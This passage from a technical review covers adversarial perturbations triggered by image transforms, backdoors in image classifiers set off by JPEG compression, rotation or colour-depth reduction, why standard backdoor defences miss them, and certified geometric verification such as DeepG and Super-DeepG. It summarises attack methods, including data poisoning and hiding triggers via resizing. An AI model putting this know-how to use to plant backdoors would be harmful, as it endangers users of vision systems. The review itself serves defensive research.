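Here η is a perturbation added after the transform. This version is simpler because gradients don't have to pass through the transform, but it trains the model to resist more than necessary, such as fine patterns that a heavy blur would have removed. It doesn't help with JPEG compression, which has no K, and with γ = 0.5 it would require a budget of 45/255 in dark areas to cover an 8/255 attack.

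The inequality also doesn't measure how well the training succeeds. Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model labels correctly under the worst perturbation within the budget. The best ImageNet classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached only 30% at a budget of 5/255. A transform with a K of 1 can't make the perturbation larger, but most images were already vulnerable to an ordinary perturbation of that size.

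### A test with matching budgets

Tan and colleagues attacked two ResNet50 models adversarially trained on ImageNet, one at a budget of 4/255 and the other at 8/255. The attacker had full access to each model and used the same budget the model was trained with. As in their dormancy test on an ordinary model, each perturbation had two triggering settings. The table shows, in per cent, how often the perturbed image kept the clean image's label before any transform, and how often the label then changed at each triggering setting.

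| Transform and settings | Trained at 4/255: same label before | Trained at 4/255: changed after | Trained at 8/255: same label before | Trained at 8/255: changed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling: 0.5, 1.5 | 87.7 | 67.3, 53.2 | 82.0 | 79.0, 49.0 |
| Blur width: 0.5, 1.5 | 76.0 | 29.3, 57.7 | 65.0 | 40.0, 61.7 |
| Gamma: 0.5, 2.0 | 99.3 | 61.7, 69.3 | 99.3 | 66.0, 75.0 |
| JPEG quality: 50, 80 | 81.7 | 48.7, 46.7 | 75.0 | 52.3, 50.8 |

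On an ordinary ResNet50, the same attack at 10/255 changed the label in at least 98.7% of cases at every setting. Adversarial training therefore helped, though some of the difference comes from the smaller budgets used to attack the adversarially trained models. The model trained at 8/255 mostly did worse than the one trained at 4/255, but it was attacked with twice the budget, so these figures can't be used to tell which training was better.

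Adversarial training also made the perturbations look more dormant. Perturbations triggered by gamma or blur were rarely or never dormant on the ordinary model, but on the trained models they usually left the label of the untransformed image unchanged. The attack did not try to change that label, so these figures don't measure robust accuracy on untransformed images. Still, someone who checked the label when the image arrived would see little wrong, and the training protected the original image much better than its transformed versions.

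The success measure can overstate the attack's success because it counts any change of label, including those the transform causes by itself. Tan and colleagues give error rates on transformed clean images only for ordinary models. If the adversarially trained models resemble the ordinary ResNet50, resizing alone could explain a large part of the label changes at half size, but changing gamma alone would explain a much smaller part of those at the gamma settings.

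The test may understate the danger in another respect. It used perturbations designed to produce particular labels, and an attacker who only wanted a wrong answer would probably succeed more often.

The gamma results are consistent with the bound. A model trained at 4/255 is trained to resist changes of up to 4 levels, but gamma correction can turn a 4-level change into one of nearly 8 levels in bright areas at γ = 2, and about 32 levels in black areas at γ = 0.5. The scaling results need another explanation, because bilinear resizing has a K of 1, so it cannot enlarge a perturbation. The most likely explanation is that the models were already not robust to small changes in half-size photographs.

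### Early robust models and current ones

Zou and colleagues report the highest success rates against adversarially trained models. They computed perturbations on an ordinary ResNet50 and tried them on four adversarially trained models from the Inception family. After resizing and compression, the attack succeeded in 93.8% to 97.1% of cases. Their best average on these models was 96.3%, which is 13.5 percentage points higher than that of the strongest existing attack they tested.

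We can infer little from these rates about adversarial training as people practise it today, because all four models come from its early years. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) first applied the method to ImageNet in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*. They found that it made models robust to single-step attacks, which follow the gradient only once, but also that some trained models did better on adversarial images than on clean ones. This happened because the attack used the true label to build the perturbation, and the models had learned to recognise the label from regularities in the perturbation. Learning to do this does little to help a model resist other attacks.

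Three of the four models used a later variant, ensemble adversarial training, which also takes perturbations from other, already trained models. According to *Image classification adversarial attack with improved resizing transformation and ensemble models*, the three are an Inception-v3 trained with two such models, another Inception-v3 trained with three, and an Inception-ResNet-v2 trained with two. This method prepares a model for transferred attacks, but the perturbations are not tailored to the model's own weaknesses as they change during training.

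Transferred attacks soon defeated these defences without relying on preprocessing. The strongest attack in *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* (2019) succeeded against adversarially trained models 93.5% of the time on average. A good new attack should therefore succeed often against such models, so a high success rate doesn't show that the trigger overcame a strong defence.

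Protection also depends on the perturbation budget. Zou and colleagues allowed changes of up to 16/255, whereas the models in Tan and colleagues' test were trained with budgets of 4/255 and 8/255. Bounds of the kind above give a defender no reason to expect protection against changes as large as 16/255.

The study's finding about low-frequency perturbations could carry over to stronger models. These perturbations survive resizing and compression, and they also transfer especially well to adversarially trained models. Smoothing the image before passing it to the generator and adding fine detail during the generator's training both greatly improved the attack on these models. An attacker can therefore use low-frequency perturbations both to survive preprocessing and to fool a robust model.

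Nobody appears to have published a test of transform-triggered perturbations on the strongest adversarially trained models of 2025 and 2026, such as those at the top of RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers. These models would probably do better than the old Inception models, but how much better is unknown. *Robust Image Classifiers Fail under Shifted Adversarial Perturbations* (Amerehi and Healy, 2025) gives some reason for caution. It argues that evaluations usually isolate one type of perturbation, and so underestimate attackers who modify their attacks or combine several.

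### Training for perturbations and transforms together

Making a model more robust to one kind of change can make it less robust to another. In 2019, Tramèr and Dan Boneh proved that in a simple statistical model, a classifier can't be fully robust both to small changes in every pixel and to spatial changes such as rotations and shifts. In their experiments, no model trained against several attacks was as robust to each of them as a model trained against that attack alone. Sandesh Kamath and colleagues reported a similar trade-off in 2021. Training with larger rotations made models less robust to pixel perturbations, and adversarial training with larger pixel perturbations made them less robust to rotations.

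The cat example suggests why. A maximum-norm attacker can reverse many faint cues at once but not a strong one, so adversarial training teaches a model to rely on strong cues. A rotation or blur can remove those cues if they depend on exact position or fine detail.

Hsiung, Tsai and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Compositional Adversarial Robustness*, trained models against combinations of the two. Their attacker can change an image's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast, rotate it, and add a perturbation limited by the maximum norm. Each change has its own permitted range, and the attacker searches for the worst setting by following the gradient:

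θ_k ← clip( θ_k + α · sign( ∇_{θ_k} L(f(A_k(x; θ_k)), y) ) )

Here A_k is one kind of change, such as rotation, θ_k is its setting, such as the angle, and the clip keeps the setting within its range. The procedure works like projected gradient descent on pixels, but adjusts a single number for each transform. It avoids trying a long list of settings, but it can get stuck at a setting that is worse than those near it but not the worst overall.

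The order of the changes also affects the result, and six changes have 720 possible orders. Rather than try them all, Hsiung and colleagues keep a table of weights for how much each change counts at each position in the sequence. They build a blended image from these weights, adjust the weights to increase the model's loss, and rescale the table so that every row and column adds up to 1. A standard assignment algorithm then picks a single order from the table. Compared with random orders, the learned order raised attack success by an average of 9% on CIFAR-10 and 7% on ImageNet.

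Models trained only against maximum-norm perturbations resisted those perturbations but were vulnerable to colour changes, rotations and combinations. Compared with several of these models, training against the combined attacks improved robust accuracy by an average of 30% to 60% for the colour changes and rotations, and by 15% to 22% when the attacker could use all six changes.

Combined training improved robustness to rotation but reduced robustness to ordinary adversarial examples. On ImageNet, accuracy under the worst rotation rose from 51.0% with ordinary adversarial training to 56.5% with combined training, while accuracy under a strong maximum-norm attack fell from 28.9% to 20.9%, a loss of more than a quarter. An attacker whose triggered perturbation fails against this model could do better with an untriggered one.

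Combined training covers part of the transform-triggered threat, because one possible order is a pixel perturbation followed by a transform. Adding a constant to every pixel leaves the size of a perturbation unchanged, and raising the contrast by a factor c multiplies it by at most c, by the same reasoning as for resizing. But the six changes do not include resizing, blur or JPEG compression, which are more common in preprocessing, and the results do not show that robustness to rotation carries over to them.

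The trade-off gives defenders a reason to train for a narrow range of transforms. A company that controls its own preprocessing can fix one resizing routine and one size, train through only those, and avoid giving up robustness to cover settings it never uses. A company that releases a model for others to run can't do this, because it doesn't know how they will process their images.

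## Do defences against backdoors help?

Most backdoor defences search for something that an attacker planted during training, so they do little against transform-triggered perturbations, where the attacker plants nothing. They also often fail against actual backdoors triggered by compression, rotation or another change to the whole image, because their designers mostly had small patterns in mind, such as a sticker on a road sign.

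### What the defences examine

Some defences check the training data. Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering, for example, compare the features a network computes for the training images and remove the images whose features differ from the rest.

Some defences inspect or repair the trained model. For each label, Neural Cleanse reconstructs the smallest pattern that makes the model give that label to any image. If one label needs a far smaller pattern than the rest, the model probably has a backdoor. Pruning removes neurons that stay inactive on clean images, because a backdoor may depend on them. Other repair methods retrain the model.

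Neither approach can find a transform-triggered perturbation, because the training data and the weights are both clean. Neural Cleanse also reconstructs a single pattern that works on every image, whereas Tan et al. and Zou et al. compute a separate perturbation for each image.

A few defences observe how the model reacts to test inputs. STRIP blends the received image with several clean ones and checks whether the label changes. A backdoor trigger tends to determine the label even after blending, so a label that rarely changes is suspicious. A dormant perturbation probably passes this check, because the model gives the photograph its usual label and blending should change that label about as easily as it would for a clean photograph. An active perturbation would probably pass too, since it is faint and blending is likely to disrupt it.

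### Training a model to respond to a transform

Duan, Hua and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Backdoor Attack via JPEG Compression*, trained models that classify images correctly until someone compresses them. Their attacker controls the whole training process and hands the finished model to the user. The training minimises

L = ℓ(f(x), y) + ℓ(f(B(x)), y_t)

where ℓ is the usual classification loss, y the true label, y_t the attacker's label and B an imitation of JPEG. The training adjusts the rounding steps in B along with the model's weights. When the researchers fixed the steps at those of quality 90, the model learned the traces of that one setting and responded much less reliably to others.

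With adjustable steps, real JPEG compression produced the attacker's label for more than 97.5% of images at quality 90 and more than 99% at qualities from 10 to 80. This held for handwritten digits, traffic signs and faces, and accuracy on uncompressed images fell by less than one percentage point. Noise, coarser colours and JPEG2000 compression did not trigger the backdoor. Within each collection, all three produced the attacker's label at exactly the same rate (0.6% for traffic signs), so the model probably gives those images that label anyway.

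Rotation works as a trigger even for an attacker who can only add images to the training data. In *Just Rotate it*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) added four stop signs, rotated by 45 degrees and labelled as speed limits, to about 39,000 images of traffic signs. The trained model classified 69% of stop signs at that angle as the speed limit. Models trained on more poisoned images also misclassified a real stop sign that the researchers had turned by hand.

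In *BATT*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2022) used a rotation of 16 degrees or a shift of six pixels as the trigger. They also rotated or shifted the remaining training images by small random amounts and kept their true labels, so that the model would respond only to the chosen rotation or shift. With 5% of the training images poisoned, both triggers succeeded more than 99.5% of the time, although rotations or shifts close to the chosen one sometimes worked too.

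*BppAttack* (Wang, Zhai and Ma, 2022) reduces colour depth from 256 levels per channel to 32 and uses dithering to hide the coarser colours. The attacker also controls the training.

### How the standard defences did

The table summarises the tests. A dash means that the researchers did not report one.

| Defence | JPEG (Duan and colleagues) | Rotation (Wu and colleagues) | Rotation or shift (Xu and colleagues) | Colour depth (*BppAttack*) |
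|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | not detected | not detected | no recognisable trigger | not detected |
| STRIP | no useful separation | caught 0% to 10% of triggered images | – | no useful separation |
| Pruning | accuracy fell faster than attack success | – | worked only above 95% pruned, with a large loss of accuracy | backdoor remained |
| Repair by retraining | 83% to 98% attack success remained | – | 62% to 100% attack success remained | backdoor remained |

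The two repair methods that Xu and colleagues tried can work well, since they cut attack success to 0.2% or less when the trigger was a small white patch.

Neural Cleanse fails because it assumes the trigger is a small pattern, and a rotation changes pixels all over the image. STRIP fails because blending an upright picture into a rotated one disrupts the rotation trigger, so the label changes as it would for a clean image. When Wu and colleagues set STRIP to reject 10% of clean images, it caught at most about 10% of the rotated ones, which is no better than rejecting images at random. The 2025 survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* likewise concludes that whole-image triggers are hard for defences that look for local anomalies.

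An attacker who controls the training can also prepare for a particular defence. Neural Cleanse detected the colour-depth backdoor when Wang and colleagues trained the model in the ordinary way. It missed the backdoor only after they added adversarial examples to the training so that the model would respond only to the exact trigger. An attacker who can only poison the data doesn't have that option.

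Checks on the training data worked better against backdoors triggered by rotation, but not reliably. On traffic signs, Spectral Signatures removed about 75% of the poisoned images along with 18% of the clean ones. On faces, it removed 4% or 40% of the poisoned images, depending on the angle. In one setting, Activation Clustering removed more than 98% of the poisoned images in four runs and none in the fifth.

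Wu and colleagues also tried rotating all training images at random, so that the model would learn to ignore rotation. On traffic signs, random angles of up to 45 degrees nearly eliminated backdoors triggered by rotations of 15, 30 and 45 degrees. But a model with a 30-degree backdoor became vulnerable at 65 to 80 degrees instead, where up to about 60% of attacks succeeded. Using random angles from the full 360 degrees removed the backdoor at every angle, but this usually lowers accuracy because some signs, such as those for left and right turns, change meaning when rotated.

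### Transforming the image, or testing the model with transforms

Defenders have long used transforms to disable ordinary triggers. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) proposed flipping or rescaling every test image. *Lite-BD* (2026) compared ten transforms against five backdoors and found that halving an image's size and enlarging it again reduced attack success the most. However, *REFINE* (2025) found that stronger transforms remove more triggers but also damage the features the model needs.

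Compression disables many faint triggers too, because they depend on fine detail. But *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression* (2026) describes triggers designed to reappear once software decompresses the image. Compressing every image would also set off the backdoor of Duan and colleagues each time, because compression supplies its trigger.

Newer defences can be very effective against patches. *Beyond Small Patches* (2026) reports an average attack success rate of 1.07% on CIFAR-10 with 7-by-7-pixel triggers under its defence. But its method works on regions of the image, and when the trigger is a rotation or compression, there is no single region to clean.

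A much simpler test should expose the JPEG backdoor. The user compresses some clean photographs and checks whether the model then gives nearly all of them the same label. Duan and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary users could discover the backdoor this way by accident, so they offer a version that needs both a secret pattern and compression. The test would miss that version, and it can't reveal a transform-triggered perturbation either, because clean photographs contain neither the pattern nor the perturbation.

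### Poisoned images that look clean until someone resizes them

Image scaling can hide an ordinary backdoor from people who inspect the training data. Quiring and Rieck (2020), in *Backdooring and Poisoning Neural Networks with Image-Scaling Attacks*, enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 256 by 256 pixels and hid a black square in some of them. The square appeared clearly only when TensorFlow shrank the images to the network's input size of 32 by 32 pixels. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the backdoor worked almost every time, just as it did when the square was left visible. The attacker can also hide the square in test images, which the model then misclassifies only after resizing.

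The researchers tested two detectors based on the same shrink-and-enlarge comparison as Decamouflage. One compares how often each brightness value occurs, and the other where in the image each value lies. Neither detected the square, because it covers too little of the image to change these statistics much.

They did better against a second kind of poisoning, in which the attacker blends a faint picture of a dog into many pictures of cats and keeps the label "cat". The model then learns to classify that particular dog as a cat. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, the brightness comparison caught 94.5% of these images and the location comparison caught 48.2%. Both rates fell sharply when Quiring and Rieck adjusted the hidden picture so that its brightness values matched those of the visible one.

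As with other image-scaling attacks, the most direct check is to look at each image at the size the network receives. Quiring and Rieck point out that automated defences against poisoning also have to run after resizing.

### What certified backdoor defences cover

Certified defences replace test results with a proof, but the proof holds only within stated limits. Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, train up to 1,000 models, each on a copy of the training data with different random noise, and let them vote. The certificate guarantees that the triggers in the training images did not affect the answer for a given test image, provided that

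√( Σ ‖δ_i‖₂² ) < R

where δ_i is the trigger in the i-th poisoned image and R is a radius computed from the votes. In tests with triggers of ℓ2 size 0.1, the method certified correct answers for 23% to 25% of attacked images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10, and for 9% to 16% of those from ImageNette.

Transforms easily exceed such limits. If a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, with values from 0 to 1, is black on the left and white on the right, shifting it six pixels to the right turns six white columns black. This changes 6 · 32 · 3 = 576 values by 1 each, so the ℓ2 size of the change is √576 = 24. Even nearly invisible compression changes an image too much. The poisoned faces of Duan and colleagues have an average signal-to-noise ratio of 42 decibels, which for images of 64 by 64 pixels means an ℓ2 change of about 0.9.

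Weber and colleagues cover only triggers with a norm limit and leave the rest to future work. For some spatial transforms, no suitable limit may exist. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026) notes that one cannot always find a distance measure under which such a trigger is small.

A larger limit would still not stop a transform-triggered perturbation. The certificate guarantees the answer the model would have given without triggers in its training data, but the perturbation causes wrong answers even in a model trained without triggers.

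Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, certify a detector that examines a finished model. It adds random noise to one image of each class and records which labels the model gives to the noisy copies. In a backdoored model, the attacker's label tends to turn up around images of every class. The detector is guaranteed to find a backdoor if its trigger changes each of these images by less than

Δ < σ · ( Φ⁻¹(1 − s) − Φ⁻¹(1 − π) )

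Here σ is the strength of the noise, s is the alarm threshold, π is the lowest share of noisy triggered copies that still get the attacker's label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For random patterns of ℓ2 size up to 0.75, the guarantee covered 98% of backdoored models on CIFAR-10 and 40% on TinyImageNet. There were false alarms for 6% of clean models on CIFAR-10 and 10% on TinyImageNet.

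The theorem applies to any kind of trigger, including a transform, if the change is small enough. If s is 0.5 and π is 0.99, the limit is about 2.3σ. Covering the six-pixel shift would then require noise with a standard deviation of about 10, ten times the range from black to white, which would leave no trace of the picture.

In *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) certify the detection of individual poisoned training images. They add noise to each image and flag those whose predicted probabilities hardly change. Their analysis treats the trigger as a pattern added to the image, so it applies better to patch triggers than to rotations.

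Limiting the number of poisoned images is more promising than limiting the size of the trigger. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) gives a certificate against up to R changed training examples combined with a small ℓ2 change to the test image. One version splits the training data into parts and trains a separate model on each, so one changed example can affect only one model. A rotated image counts as one changed example, no matter how many of its pixels differ.

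The limit on changes to the test image still excludes a rotation, but the defender can compute the certificate for the rotated image itself, with no further change allowed. The certificate then shows that R poisoned examples could not have altered the answer for that image, although the answer may still be wrong.

With 100 parts, 50 poisoned examples could control half of the models, so the certificate can't cover that many. It might cover the four stop signs of Wu and colleagues, but not the 2,500 CIFAR-10 images that Xu and colleagues poisoned. The defender also has to control the training, so the certificate can't protect someone who downloads a finished model like that of Duan and colleagues.

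A certificate computed on the finished model proves that the model gives an image the same label at every setting of a transform within a chosen range, however the model was trained. If a backdoor changes an image's label at 16 degrees of rotation, no valid certificate for that image can include 16 degrees. A certificate against rotation therefore rules out label changes caused by a backdoor, as well as those an ordinary model makes by mistake, for that image and range.

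## How can one prove that no rotation or rescaling in a range changes the answer?

A certificate for a range of rotations must cover every angle in it, so testing can't produce one. Between any two tested angles lie infinitely many others, and the model might err at any of them. Deterministic verification instead proves that

f(T(x; θ)) = y for every θ between θ₁ and θ₂

for one image x with true label y. The proof holds with certainty, whereas a certificate from randomized smoothing holds only with a stated probability.

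These proofs work well for small networks and simple pictures. The best results show that no rotation of up to 30 degrees in either direction changes the answer for 98 of 100 handwritten digits. For small photographs in 200 classes, they show this for 18 of 100, with rotations of up to 5 degrees.

### Enclosing every transformed image

To rotate an image, software finds the point in the original that lands on each pixel of the result. This point usually falls between pixels, so the software mixes the four nearest values, a method called bilinear interpolation. As the rotation angle θ changes, the point moves along an arc and the pixel's value p(θ) follows an irregular curve.

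Computing the exact set of rotated images and passing it through a network is intractable, so a verifier encloses the set in a larger one with a simpler shape. It then computes, layer by layer, lower and upper bounds on each value in the network for images in the larger set. If the lower bound on the true class's score is above the upper bound on every other class's score, the network gives the same label to every image in the larger set, including every rotated image.

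If the scores overlap, the verifier has proved nothing either way. The model may fail at some angle, or the enclosure may contain images that the model misclassifies but that aren't rotations of x.

The simplest enclosure gives each pixel a lowest and a highest value. It is very loose because it ignores how pixels change together. Suppose a rotation brightens one pixel from 0 to 1 while darkening its neighbour from 1 to 0, and a neuron adds the two. The sum is always 1, but the intervals only bound it between 0 and 2. If the verifier instead writes the pixels as t and 1 − t, where t depends on the angle, it gets exactly 1. Bounds that depend on the angle are therefore much more useful than fixed ones.

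### Three steps for one pixel

DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, finds one straight line below each pixel's curve p(θ) and one above it. It computes the lower line a·θ + b in three steps, and the upper line in the same way.

DeepG first samples some angles and fits the line that stays at or below all the sampled pixel values with the smallest average gap. For one pixel of a handwritten digit, Balunović and colleagues sampled five angles between 0 and 45 degrees and got the line 1.07 − 0.90θ, with θ in radians. This line is not yet a valid lower bound, because at θ = 0 it gives 1.07 and no pixel can be brighter than 1.

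The second step limits how fast the gap r(θ) = p(θ) − (a·θ + b) can change between samples. The limit L depends on how fast the source point moves and how sharply neighbouring pixels differ. A point 14 pixels from the centre, for example, moves about a quarter of a pixel per degree. In an interval of width w, no angle is more than w/2 from the midpoint, so

r(θ) ≥ r(midpoint) − L · w/2

In the third step, DeepG lowers the line until this guaranteed gap is nowhere negative. For the pixel above, it lowered the line by 0.10, to 0.97 − 0.90θ.

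Suppose the gap between the curve and the line below it is 0.02 at the midpoint of an interval 0.1 degrees wide, and it can change by at most 0.5 per degree. The gap is then at least 0.02 − 0.5 · 0.05 = −0.005 across the interval, so DeepG must lower the line by 0.005. The curve may never dip below the original line, but one measurement isn't enough to rule that out.

Splitting the interval in half gives two midpoints, each at most 0.025 degrees from any angle in its half, so the deduction falls from 0.025 to 0.0125. If the gaps at the new midpoints are 0.018 and 0.021, the guaranteed gaps are 0.0055 and 0.0085. Both are positive, so the line does not need to move. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the smallest guaranteed gap until further splitting could improve the bound by at most a chosen tolerance.

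A defender can also split the range, for example into 60 pieces of one degree each, and run both DeepG and the network verifier on every piece. The curve is nearly straight over one degree, so two lines enclose it tightly. The whole range is certified if every piece passes.

Balunović and colleagues compared these lines with fixed intervals on the same networks. For rotations of up to 30 degrees, DeepG certified 87.8% of the digits that the network labelled correctly, while intervals certified 7.1%. For shifts of up to two pixels in each direction, DeepG certified 77.0% and intervals certified none.

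### From DeepG to Super-DeepG

DeepG is slow because it calls a linear-programming solver for each pixel and splits intervals one after another. Neither step suits graphics processors, which are fast only when they do the same calculation on many numbers at once. *Certified geometric robustness* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, April 2026) introduces Super-DeepG, which replaces both steps with formulas. The researchers, at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing.

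The new first step uses the fact that the best lower line must touch at least one sampled value. If it touched none, raising it slightly would shrink every gap. Super-DeepG therefore considers the lines through each sample θ_p in turn. To stay below the other samples, such a line needs a slope a with

max over θ_k < θ_p of s_k ≤ a ≤ min over θ_k > θ_p of s_k

where s_k is the slope from sample p to sample k. The best slope is always at one end of this range, so the program only has to compare a few candidates per pixel. It finds a line as good as the solver's, and ten samples turned out to be enough.

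For the third step, Super-DeepG cuts the interval into N equal pieces in advance instead of searching for the worst one. To match DeepG's tolerance ε, it needs

N ≥ L · w / (2ε)

The fastest change Cohen and colleagues found in the rotated digits was 29 per radian, about 0.5 per degree. With a tolerance of 0.001, a one-degree interval needs about 0.5 / 0.002 = 250 pieces, which a graphics processor can check at once.

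The table compares the two programs on the same networks and the first 100 test images of each collection. The "correct" column counts images that the network labels correctly without any transform, which is the most any method could certify.

| Images and range | Correct | DeepG certified | Super-DeepG certified | DeepG, seconds per image | Super-DeepG, seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
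| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 98 | 98 | 98 | 210.72 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 74 | 65 | 65 | 2,389.70 | 7.58 |
| MNIST, scaling ±2% | 100 | 98 | 99 | 4.25 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 79 | 69 | 75 | 248.13 | 0.83 |
| CIFAR-10, shearing ±2% | 72 | 69 | 69 | 278.29 | 0.71 |
| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel each way | 99 | 98 | 98 | 460.93 | 1.34 |

The headline speedup of 526 times, in the first row, comes partly from the hardware, since DeepG ran on an ordinary processor and Super-DeepG on a data-centre graphics card. It also depends on the settings. With six-degree pieces instead of one-degree pieces, the speedup was 42 times, and both programs certified only 86 digits.

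The networks are small, with two or three convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones. Super-DeepG also handled a larger network for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. That network labelled 59 of 100 photographs correctly. Super-DeepG certified 18 of those 59 for rotations of up to 5 degrees, 36 for scaling of up to 2% and 48 for shearing of up to 2%, taking about three to four seconds per photograph.

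The scaling ranges are tiny compared with the triggers that Tan and colleagues used, such as shrinking to half size. "Scaling" here means zooming the picture within a fixed grid of pixels, whereas resizing before classification changes the number of pixels.

### Tighter bounds or more pieces

A straight line fits badly when the range is wide and the pixel's curve bends. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) replaced each line with two joined segments. They tested this method, PWL, without splitting the ranges. For one convolutional network and 50 digits, PWL raised the certified share from 20% to 48% for rotations of 10 degrees, and from 0% to 10% for scaling by 1.3. The average time was about 17 minutes per image for the rotations and 28 for the scaling.

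Batten and colleagues avoided splitting the range into pieces because every extra piece means running the whole procedure again. With Super-DeepG, each piece takes little extra computation. When Cohen and colleagues used six-degree pieces to match PWL's published test on ±30° rotations, Super-DeepG certified 86 digits and PWL, which has more precise bounds, certified 91. With one-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98 and took 0.40 seconds per image, compared with the 28.3 seconds that Batten and colleagues had reported on other hardware. For a single transform, many simple bounds now seem to work better than a few elaborate ones.

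### Training networks that are easier to verify

The enclosure adds images that no rotation produces, and these act on the network like noise added to the original. A network that tolerates noise is therefore easier to certify. Balunović and colleagues trained the same digit classifier in several ways and certified it for shifts of up to two pixels. The certified share was 12.0% with ordinary training, 20.2% with adversarial training, 46.5% with training on randomly shifted images, and 77.0% with the last two combined. The combination did not reduce accuracy on clean digits.

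Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, put the verifier itself into the training. Their method minimises

κ · ℓ( f(T(x; θ)), y ) + (1 − κ) · ℓ( f̂(X_θ), y )

Here θ is a random setting, ℓ is the usual classification loss, X_θ is an enclosure of all images with settings close to θ, and f̂ is the worst scores the verifier's bounds allow inside it. The weight κ balances accuracy against provability. This loss covers every image in the enclosure, whereas adversarial training can miss the worst one.

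Training needs a verifier that runs in a fraction of a second, so Yang and colleagues returned to fixed intervals. Their program computes the interpolation weights once for each range of settings and reuses them for every image. On networks trained this way, it certified 94.2% of 10,000 digits for rotations of up to 30 degrees, taking less than half a millisecond per digit. The method depends on this training. On a CIFAR-10 network trained without it, Cohen and colleagues could use intervals to certify at most 23% of images for rotations of up to 10 degrees, however finely they split the range, compared with 65% for Super-DeepG.

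The training can also greatly reduce accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, the better of Yang and colleagues' two networks for rotation labelled 32.2% of photographs correctly and had a certified share of 17.4% for rotations up to 5 degrees. Super-DeepG reached a similar share, 18%, on a network that was 59% accurate and had no such training. The two tests used different networks and Super-DeepG's covered only 100 images, but they suggest a better verifier can achieve as much as specialised training.

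Training helped much more for a network that predicts a car's steering angle from a camera image. For rotations of up to 2 degrees, the verifier couldn't exclude any steering angle between −90 and 90 degrees without it. With it, the guaranteed range was 5.4 degrees wide on average. The trained network's average error on unrotated images was also 5.4 degrees, compared with 6.1 with ordinary training and 4.9 with a standard method of preventing overfitting.

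### Several transforms at once

DeepG treats a sequence of transforms as a single function and fits its bounds to the final pixel value, because bounding each transform separately would loosen the bounds somewhat at every stage. Balunović and colleagues used it to certify 72% of digits, compared with 1% using fixed intervals, against shearing, rotation and scaling of up to 2% or 2 degrees combined with slight changes in contrast and brightness.

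Over wider ranges, with scaling of up to 5%, rotation of up to 5 degrees and small changes in contrast and brightness, the share of images certified fell to 34%. Testing 100 random combinations of these changes on each image produced no error on any digit, so many of the uncertified images may well be safe even though DeepG couldn't prove it.

Each additional parameter multiplies the work. If one parameter needs 250 pieces, two need 62,500 and three need more than 15 million. Super-DeepG's formulas cover any number of parameters, but its published tests use at most two, for shifts.

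Camera movement adds perspective, which none of these transforms can reproduce. Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, extended PWL to pictures of flat surfaces, such as road signs and runways, seen from a moving camera. When the camera turned sideways, the certified share of digits fell from 76% for a range of 1 degree to 25% for 5 degrees and zero for 10. They didn't split these ranges, though doing so would probably have raised the shares.

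Their case study was a classifier that tells a pilot whether the runway is visible. They could certify only 16% of its test images for camera shifts of 10 centimetres, and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. Nobody had trained it for robustness, so the low percentages may reflect weaknesses in the classifier as well as loose bounds.

### Proofs about systems that act

Unlike an image classifier's output, a controller's output affects what its camera shows next. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*, by Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025), extends DeepG to such controllers. In Acrobot, one of the paper's test systems, a motor swings two linked arms. The first arm rotates about a fixed point and the second about the end of the first, so no single transform describes how the whole image changes.

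Estornell and colleagues give each arm its own image, its own transform and a mask α that marks the pixels it covers. DeepG bounds every image and mask over the possible arm angles. The verifier then combines the bounds according to the rule for layering pictures, which for one object is

pixel = α · object + (1 − α) · background

It passes the result through the controller to bound the possible actions, and through the equations of motion to bound the next angles and speeds. Those bounds become the starting range for the next step.

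On Acrobot and two other simulated control problems, the method gave useful bounds for several steps ahead. The bounds widen at every step because each is computed from the previous one, which is already loose. Bounding the camera image took up to 26 seconds per step at 100 by 100 pixels. The method also requires exact equations of motion and a scene that separates neatly into objects, which are available in a simulator but not on a real road.

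### Where the proofs stop

Verifying the network is now usually the bottleneck. Deciding whether a network is robust is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. According to *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025), exact verifiers can take exponentially long, and approximate ones lose precision as networks get deeper. When Balunović and colleagues certified a CIFAR-10 network with 558,000 neurons for rotations of up to 2 degrees, computing the pixel bounds took 25 seconds per image and verifying the network took 1,652. None of these studies certified a network for full-size ImageNet photographs, the kind used in the attacks of Tan and colleagues and Zou and colleagues.

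*Towards Verifying the Geometric Robustness of Large-scale Neural Networks* (2023) presents a method that tests the model at selected settings, without analysing its layers, and keeps subdividing the parts of the range that look most dangerous. The search converges on the worst setting if there is a limit to how fast the model's output can change, even if that limit is unknown. But without knowing the limit, a defender who stops early can't tell how much the output might change between tested settings, so the result is evidence, not yet a proof.

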